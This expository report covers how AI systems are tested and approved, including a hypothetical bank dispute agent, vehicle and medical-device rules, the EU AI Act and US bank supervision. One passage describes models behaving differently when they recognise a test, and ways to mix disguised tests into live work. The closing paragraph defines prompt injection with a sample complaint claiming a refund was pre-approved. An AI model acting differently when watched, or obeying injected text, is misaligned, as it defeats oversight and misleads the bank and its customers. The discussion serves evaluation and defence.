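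Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The tasks were few and came from one unusual employer, so the exact scores wouldn't carry over to a bank, but the gap between benchmark scores and usable work probably would, because its causes are general. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test. A supplier's benchmark scores can help the bank decide which agents to try, but they can't replace a test on the bank's own disputes.

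A test result also applies only to conditions at the time of the test. Merchants change their receipts, carriers change their tracking systems, and fraudsters learn what the agent will accept, so the bank has to keep measuring after launch. If senior clerks recheck a random 1% of the agent's decisions, they will see about 8,300 a year. If the failure rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, they would find a wrongful settlement about every six weeks. That is slow, but the bank could detect the rise sooner by checking more decisions of the kinds most likely to change.

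The most troubling possibility is that the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution fully only then. A language model can develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it, because its training includes many artificial tasks, and models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Running more test cases doesn't solve this problem, because the results would still show only how the agent behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

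The bank can make tests harder for the agent to distinguish from live work. Test disputes with round amounts, invented shops and perfect spelling are easy to recognise, so the bank should make them as untidy as real disputes and mix them into the live queue, with the payment system set to block any refunds they produce. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in formal tests and live work. If the agent refuses 8% of missing-parcel claims in formal tests but 12% of similar claims in live work, the bank should find out why before relying on either figure.

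## Approval of AI products: vehicles, medical devices and the EU AI Act

A company that has tested its system and written a safety case may still need a public authority's permission to sell or use it. At one extreme, the authority examines the evidence and tests the product before it can be sold. At the other, the company declares that its own product complies, and the authority steps in only when something goes wrong.

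| Route | What the company files | Who checks before launch | What the decision covers | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle rules | No application; it certifies its own cars | The company | Equipment such as brakes and airbags | The company checks again; the regulator can seek a recall |
| California permit | An application that states the operating domain | State motor vehicle department | Where and how driverless cars may run | A wider domain needs approval |
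| EU vehicle type approval | A description of the system, safety evidence and a declaration | National authority or its testing body | Every car built to one design | Relevant changes go back to the authority |
| US medical devices | Evidence of equivalence, or of safety and effectiveness | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | One device for a stated use | Significant changes need a new application, unless an approved plan covers them |
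| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and a declaration | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | One system for a stated purpose | Substantial changes need a new assessment, unless the provider planned them from the start |

### Permission to put driverless cars on the road

American car makers certify their own vehicles. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, sets the standards, and makers can sell a car they declare compliant without prior approval. NHTSA can later test the car, investigate defects and order a recall. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective. That requirement is easier to meet for braking distance than for judgement in traffic, and no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA is instead updating its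 voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and work zones, and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules.

States fill part of the gap with permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for deploying them. A company has to specify which roads its cars will use and in what conditions, and it needs the department's approval before expanding from city streets to freeways, for example.

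In the European Union, an authority approves a car's design before sale, and the approval covers every car built to that design. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the maker of a driverless system to file information including the operating domain, the safety concept, the test results and the uncertainty in those results. The maker sets its own acceptance criteria, drawing on accident data and the performance of careful drivers where these are available. The authority therefore has to judge whether the criteria are reasonable as well as whether the car meets them. An identification number links each car to the software the authority approved.

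Approval doesn't entitle a company to run taxis, because member states still control traffic and local transport services. The scheme for driverless vehicles also lets companies register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type in the EU each year. At that rate, a single type would need three years to match the 4,488 cars in Waymo's fleet. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the cap with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

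Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible when a vehicle drives itself. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company then becomes responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. If nobody is in the driving seat, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation after launch. It plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and has not yet finalised the safety principles on which authorisation will depend.

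A UN forum voted in June 2026 for common rules on automated driving, but they are not yet in force as a binding regulation. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, under which countries do not recognize each other's approvals, as CTV News reported. Both versions rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*.

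The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The treaty had 62 parties at the time of the vote, so 13 objections would block the regulation. The treaty's timetable rules out the date UN News had expected, about a month after the vote. American law won't change in January, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, though manufacturers may adopt it as a benchmark.

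### How California narrowed Waymo's permission

Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways on 18 May 2026. The DMV imposed restrictions and required corrections, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall is a formal notice of a vehicle's safety defect and of the maker's plan to fix it. Waymo's fix is usually a software update, which doesn't require taking the car to a garage.

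Waymo returned to the freeways, and similar incidents followed. Its recall documents list eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 10 November, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. The next day, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard" to public safety because of the workers in those zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

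The DMV removed the type of road where the failures occurred from Waymo's permit and let the cars continue on city streets. It could do this because a permit is tied to an operating domain. Waymo had to prove that it had solved the problem, whereas a federal regulator that wants to force a recall has to establish the defect itself.

Waymo filed two federal recalls on 19 November, each covering its entire fleet. One concerned cars that respond wrongly to hand signals from police, which Waymo had already addressed with an update completed on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no remedy for that problem, so it stopped the cars from using freeways while it looked for one. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

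Waymo's good crash record did not reveal this problem, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and crash statistics don't include a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone. There were eleven incidents in 40 days, but the failure rate also depends on how many closures the cars passed correctly.

NHTSA is also investigating whether a software fix that Waymo released in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

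European type approval might not have caught the freeway problem either. The EU rules list road works and police officers among the things a driverless car may have to handle, so an authority could include a closed lane in its tests. But if a car wrongly enters 1 closure in 100, an authority that stages 20 closures has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Medical devices and the device that came before

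The FDA approves medical devices before sale and asks for more evidence when a device is riskier or of a new kind. Most AI devices use the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares its device with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. If a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, the maker can request a "De Novo" classification, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which makers must show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials.

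Under 510(k), a device must be "substantially equivalent" to its predicate, which requires that it have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker's data must show that the device is at least as safe and effective. For example, the maker of a program that reads brain scans and moves suspected bleeds to the top of a radiologist's list might compare it with an older program for the same job by running it on stored scans with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. The maker often doesn't need to test the program on new patients.

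Comparing each device with its predicate makes approval faster, but small losses can build up. Suppose reviewers accept a program whose detection rate for bleeds is 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, because a difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance. Five such steps could lower the rate from 95% to 85%, even though each device looked equivalent to the one before. Also requiring a fixed minimum detection rate would prevent this.

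A 510(k) decision also covers a particular version of a device. If the maker retrains its model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant, so a company that retrains its model this way every three months could spend most of the year under review.

### Approving updates in advance

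In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes its planned updates, how it will build and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. Updates outside the plan go through the ordinary rules.

For the brain-scan program, a plan might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

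| Part of the plan | What the maker commits to |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain on new scans; add one new brand of scanner |
| Excluded changes | New diseases, use on children, or decisions without a radiologist |
| Data | Scans from at least five hospitals; nobody may train on the test set |
| Test | 400 scans with confirmed bleeds and 600 without |
| Pass mark | At least 90% of bleeds found overall and on each brand of scanner; false alarms on no more than 8% of clear scans |
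| Release | Tell hospitals what changed; keep the old version ready to restore |

The maker retrains the program and tests it. The new version finds 376 of the 400 bleeds, or 94%, and gives false alarms on 36 of the 600 clear scans, or 6%. Both results pass. But 80 of the scans with bleeds came from the new brand of scanner, and the program found only 68 of those, or 85%. That is below the pass mark for that brand, so the maker can't release the new version for those scanners. It can still release it for the older ones if the plan allows a partial release. The maker should decide whether to allow that before it sees the results, because afterwards it will have a reason to say yes.

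The overall score of 94% on 400 cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 96%, which stays above the pass mark. For the new scanner, the interval is about 76% to 91%, so the program might meet the standard there and have scored low by chance. The maker can collect more scans and run one new test, whose size it fixes in advance.

Under the plan, the FDA rules on the method for judging updates instead of on each update. This works only if the pass marks measure the right thing. If the plan had set only an overall pass mark, the maker could have released, with the FDA's permission, a program that missed 15% of bleeds on the new scanner. As a further safeguard, the law requires a later maker that uses this program as a predicate to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one that the first maker changed under its plan.

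### Recalls soon after clearance

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty devices, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

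Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of how the device performs on patients or their data. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push those companies to launch early, and they recommend more clinical testing or closer monitoring after sale.

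The study found an association, but other factors could explain part of it. Large public companies probably sell to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The 43% figure is also hard to interpret because many of the devices were new. A device authorised in mid-2024 could have had an early recall by the time of the study but not a late one, so early recalls are overrepresented. A recall may also concern a minor fault or a part of the device unrelated to AI. The finding about missing validation still deserves weight, since diagnostic and measurement errors are the faults that a test on patient data is most likely to uncover.

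Generative AI fits these routes badly. Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot can answer questions about chest pain without FDA review. A company that claims a medical purpose has to define one use for a model that can respond to almost anything, and may find no predicate. When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any such device. A change control plan governs the maker's updates, but an agent that orders tests or adjusts doses can act differently from one patient to the next without an update. Its maker would therefore also have to limit the actions it can take.

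### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its main approval rules to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law already requires an outside assessment. Much medical AI falls into this group. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education, biometrics, policing and access to essential services. Some listed systems are exempt if they do only a narrow preparatory task, but not if they profile people.

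The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose and has no separate category for agents. Annex III lists systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but not systems that handle card disputes, so the bank's agent would probably not be high-risk. That would change if the bank began using the agent's findings to set customers' credit scores. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

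For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, through a procedure called internal control. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would check its quality management system against the Act, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that its development process matches the documents. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider reviews the software before an employer uses it, although authorities can demand the documents later.

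A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated. It reviews the quality system and the technical documentation, and it can ask for the training and test data or run its own tests. The notified body that already assesses a medical device also assesses the AI in it. Providers of face recognition and other biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise they need a notified body.

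The Act treats planned updates much as the FDA does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Under internal control, however, the provider both writes and approves the plan for these changes.

### Waiting for the standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Without a harmonised standard, the provider has to work out for itself what the Act means by, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and an authority may later disagree.

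The standards are late. The Commission first gave the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, until April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. In October 2025 they agreed to let AI standards skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then be left for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company may therefore build its procedures around an edition that the committee has already begun to revise.

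The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC announced at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has checked that it matches the Act and listed it, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation. It doesn't specify how accurately hiring software should rank applicants, so providers also need the rest of the series.

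The EU responded by postponing the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, cites delays in standards and in setting up national assessment arrangements as a reason. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk obligations would have applied. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the new dates.

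| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus also narrowed the rules. AI that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery is no longer subject to the full high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Some notified bodies that already assess other products may assess AI for a transitional period while they wait for designation under the Act.

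The delay will still matter after 2027, because the Act generally applies to older systems only when their design changes significantly. An employer could buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years before its provider had to carry out a conformity assessment. Buyers who want an assessment sooner will have to ask for it in the contract.

### What prior approval costs and what it prevents

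Critics of prior approval argue that it keeps useful systems from people who would benefit, and driverless cars are a good example. Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes is about 3.1 per million miles lower than the human rate. If an approval procedure delayed 100 million miles of Waymo driving and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 310 more injury crashes, and the people hurt would not know that the regulator's caution had contributed.

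That calculation assumes that the regulator knows the system is safer. Waymo can show this for city streets because it has driven on them for years. A new company's system might be better than human drivers or much worse, so delaying its approval could lead to more injuries or fewer. The argument is therefore stronger for extending a permission that a company has used well than for granting a first one.

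Harms discovered after approval don't always justify stricter checks beforehand. Lane closures vary so much that a few staged tests would probably have missed Waymo's fault, and a longer approval process might have caused delay without finding it. By contrast, the maker of the brain-scan program could clinically validate it on a thousand stored scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, probably within weeks. Requiring this before approval would delay useful devices very little.

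Products whose failures are hard to notice, including the bank's agent, need more evidence before launch and regular sample checks afterwards, because a regulator can't narrow a permission in response to failures that nobody reports. Road crews, police and other drivers saw Waymo's cars in closed lanes, so the DMV could act within two days of the last three closed-lane incidents. But when a program fails to flag a bleed, the result may look like an ordinary delay in a busy hospital, and a rejected job applicant seldom learns how software ranked the application.

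## What bank supervisors expect before an AI agent is used

American banks can start using most models without a supervisor's permission. The few exceptions include models that large banks use to calculate their required capital. The bank itself decides whether a model is fit for use, but the supervisor's examiners may ask it to justify that decision months later, so it needs to record its reasons and evidence before launch.

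### Managing the risk of a model

Banks used statistical models to price loans and spot fraud long before language models existed. Model risk management is the practice of testing, approving, monitoring and limiting such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the main parts of this practice.

The bank enters the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. It then judges the model's "materiality", or how much depends on it, by combining its exposure, such as the value of the loans it affects, with the importance of its purpose. Many banks sort models into tiers by materiality. A model that affects $10 billion of mortgages would go in the top tier and get the most rigorous checks. If a model forecasts queues at branches, the bank might only list it and watch for wider use.

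Validation tests whether the model works and where it stops working. Reviewers first assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design and data suit the job. A model for predicting loan defaults would do badly in this review if it were built only on data from years of rising house prices. In outcomes analysis, reviewers compare predictions with results. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number would usually fall between 170 and 230. A count of 290 suggests that the model is wrong or the economy has changed. Ongoing monitoring repeats such comparisons as customers and markets change.

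Sound practice also includes "effective challenge", critical analysis by experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing to get changes made. Whoever writes the case for rejecting the dispute agent needs that standing too, or managers can record the objections and launch the agent anyway.

### The revision of April 2026

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main American guidance on model risk for the next 15 years. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' models underestimated how many losses would occur together and too few independent people challenged them.

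On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

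The guidance covers only part of the bank's dispute system. It applies to the statistical fraud score that the agent consults, but not to the $500 refund limit, because a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it doesn't count as a model. It also excludes the agent, even though the agent is harder to understand than the score or the limit. The bank still has to control the agent, because the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out.

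### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). US federal documents have used the term "super intelligence" for AI since an executive order in September, and it covers ordinary AI tools as well as the most advanced. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit. Its main principle is that controls may need to be stronger where a failure or misuse would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

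*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may record under permitted use: what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank has already recorded most of this as the agent's operating domain and authority, but it hasn't yet specified who may start the agent. If the marketing department began using it to issue goodwill refunds, none of the bank's test results would apply.

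To classify the risk, a bank can consider the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse them, how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its data are, and which other systems depend on it. The OCC includes an example method for sorting uses into tiers, but banks don't have to adopt it. A bank might use the same factors to create its own simple scheme with three tiers.

| The bank's tier | What the system may do | Example |
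|---|---|---|
| Low | Draft material that staff check | Summarise complaints for clerks |
| Medium | Recommend decisions that staff approve | Propose a refund and wait for a clerk |
| High | Act on customers' money without approval of each case | Settle disputes as the agent does now |

The agent belongs in the high tier because it makes about 830,000 decisions a year, and one flaw could affect all of them. A manager might argue for the medium tier because no single dispute exceeds $500 and the bank can correct a mistake, but the bank can't correct wrongful refusals that customers never contest.

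The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If each of the agent's decisions took five minutes to approve, the bank would need about 40 clerks. They might not catch many mistakes, because if the agent meets the bank's target, each clerk would see only about two wrongful settlements a year and would probably stop looking for them.

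It makes more sense to require human approval for only some of the agent's decisions. If the agent refuses 8% of claims, three or four clerks could approve every refusal. Refunds could go through without approval, because the payment system's daily limit already caps the loss. The bank should occasionally add a refusal it knows is wrong to the clerks' queue, to check that they are still reading what they approve.

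### What an examiner might ask to see

The framework isn't a checklist for dispute agents, but its components suggest the following requests.

| Component | Evidence an examiner might request |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The agent's domain and authority, and the payment rules that enforce them |
| Risk classification | The agent's tier, the reasons for it, and a review after each material change |
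| Accountability | The name of the person responsible for the agent |
| Human control | Results of a timed drill in which staff had to stop a staged fraud |
| Supplier risk | The bank's own validation of a model whose code it can't inspect |
| Testing | Error rates overall and by customer group, and results of repeated runs |
| Auditability | The full record of one refusal that the examiner picks |
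| Resilience | A tested plan for working without the agent |
| Independent challenge | The case for rejection, and what the bank changed because of it |

Repeated runs matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the bank puts 2,000 old disputes through the agent five times each, and 40 of them get a refund on some runs and a refusal on others. The two answers can't both be right, so at least 40 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, which is 40 times the target. The bank can work this out without knowing the correct answers. But consistent answers don't show that the agent is right, because it can make the same mistake on every run.

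The bank's audit record has to include the complaint, the records the agent consulted, the merchant's reply, the model version and the payment request to be useful. The agent's written explanation is worth keeping too, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision, so the examiner should be able to check the refusal against the records without relying on the explanation.

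Buying the agent from a supplier doesn't excuse the bank from validating it. The Federal Reserve accepts that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still considers it sound practice to understand a supplier's model and monitor its results. Where reviewers can't examine a model's theory, they can compare its answers with those of other models. For the dispute agent, that means relying heavily on outcomes analysis, which the bank has already begun by running the agent alongside its clerks. The contract determines what the bank can demand from the supplier.

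### What examiners can enforce

The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. The April guidance isn't enforceable either, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

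In practice, banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. One reason is that an examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that goes to the bank's board. A final rule described in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) has narrowed that power. Examiners at the OCC and the FDIC may now issue one only in two situations:

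- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and this has materially harmed its finances, could reasonably be expected to, or could create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.
- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law.

For anything less serious, examiners can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free not to act on.

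Suppose the bank has $5 billion of capital and its agent wrongly settles 1 dispute in 100, a hundred times the target. Its 8,300 errors a year, at $500 each, would cost about $4 million, less than a thousandth of the bank's capital. An examiner could hardly call that material harm to the bank's finances, even though thousands of customers and merchants had lost money. The examiner would instead need to show that the bank had broken a law, such as the federal requirement that credit card issuers investigate complaints about goods that never arrived.

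By contrast, an examiner could at least argue that operating without a limit on daily refunds threatens the bank's finances, because a fraud that cost $500 million would take a tenth of its capital. The rule therefore gives examiners more power over rare disasters than over frequent small injustices.

### The state playbook

In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 state-supervised banks with $8.38 trillion in assets, an average of about $2.4 billion per bank. Most are therefore far below the $30 billion at which the federal agencies expect their model guidance to matter most.

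A small bank is also less likely to employ anyone who can validate a language model. A list of questions is useful even without legal force, because the bank can ask a supplier those questions before buying anything. The dispute agent's bank has a national charter, so the OCC examines it instead, but it could use the same questions.

### Flexibility or a missing standard

Supporters of the federal approach argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance because it leaves room for responsible innovation. Even the critical article in American Banker accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk management and governance practices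 to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also argues that examiners already have usable tools.

American Banker objects that the agencies removed a framework that didn't fit AI agents but put nothing in its place. That framework, SR 11-7, gave each model an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input, and it is less clear who is responsible for the result. The OCC's framework partly addresses these problems by covering accountability and dependencies between systems, but banks can't tell from it what would be good enough.

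Other critics worry that examiners will lose leverage over banks. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The head of the OCC is also limiting how many days examiners can spend at each bank, according to *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026). State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

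The supporters are right about rules that prescribe methods, but that is a weak reason to have no standard for results. Regulators could require any bank whose agent acts on customers' money to set a maximum error rate, then measure and report the agent's actual rate. The lack of a standard also weakens the power examiners still have. They can criticise a bank on financial grounds only if it departs from "generally accepted" prudent practice, and little such practice exists for AI agents.

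### Britain, Singapore and the EU

Britain's model risk principles, in force since May 2024, apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles say a named senior manager should be responsible for model risk, and their definition of a model includes one whose output is a decision in words. Singapore's financial regulator went further in November 2025, proposing guidelines that explicitly cover AI agents. Under the proposal, financial institutions would keep an AI inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

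The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also lets European authorities oversee suppliers. They can designate a technology company as critical to the financial system, then demand information from it, inspect it and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The authorities published the first list of 19 designated companies in November 2025. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Britain has a similar scheme, in which the Treasury designates the suppliers.

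DORA is about keeping services secure and available, so it would help the bank if its supplier's service failed or hackers broke in, but not if an agent ran without interruption and refused the wrong customers. American regulators can examine some services that outside companies perform for banks, but they mostly rely on each bank to manage its own suppliers.

Bowman said in July that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, aimed to finish its report on sound practices for AI later in 2026, according to *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026).

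### Many banks, few models

Supervisors also worry about many banks depending on the same few AI companies. Suppose ten banks use dispute agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰ if the failures are independent, but close to 1 in 100 if the likely cause is a flaw in a language model that all ten agents share. An examiner at any one of the banks would see the same 1% risk in both cases.

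The Federal Reserve's guidance tells banks to consider how several models might fail together because they share data or assumptions, but it excludes agents and covers only failures within a single bank. The OCC's framework covers agents but doesn't require a bank to add up its AI risks. Supervisors could see where agents at different banks rely on the same model if every bank's inventory recorded the underlying model and version each agent uses, and someone compared the inventories.

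Supervisors are acting on related fears, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources. American regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

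If the dispute agent's model became unavailable, for example, recovery would be difficult because clerks who normally handle about 680 disputes each working day would face 4,000. The bank could hire temporary staff, but nine other banks might be looking for the same people that week. A second supplier would be a better fallback, provided that the bank has already tested that supplier's agent and that the agent runs on a different model.

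## Relying on a supplier: certificates, contracts and updates

Examiners will hold the bank responsible for its dispute agent, even though other companies own the agent's code, its training data and the language model it runs on. The bank can test the agent's decisions itself, but it can't watch how the supplier's engineers work or know what they will release next month. So it has to rely on certificates for evidence about the supplier's past work, and on a contract for some control over future changes.

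### What each certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the supplier as an organisation. An auditor checks that the supplier has a management system for AI (policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and a routine for correcting problems) and that staff use it. The auditor might read the risk assessment for the dispute agent but wouldn't measure how many disputes the agent gets wrong. A supplier that had recorded the risk and followed its own procedures could keep its certificate while selling an agent that wrongly settles 1 dispute in 100.

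ISO/IEC 42006, released in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), applies to the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies so that these certifiers are competent to judge matters such as data quality and transparency, according to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS. A buyer should check that the certifier's accreditation covers 42001 specifically. For example, the British standards body BSI, which also certifies companies, lists accreditation for 42001 from the American, Dutch and British authorities.

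A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls a company applies to the systems it runs for customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional, so the buyer has to check which ones the supplier chose. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the supplier requires a second engineer to approve every release. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might pick 25 releases from the past year and check that each was approved. This helps the bank because an unapproved release could change the agent overnight, though an approved release can still contain a bad model.

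AIUC-1 is a certification for the agent itself, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has more than 50 controls and covers risks outside the scope of SOC 2, such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a customer might write in a complaint that the bank has already approved the refund.

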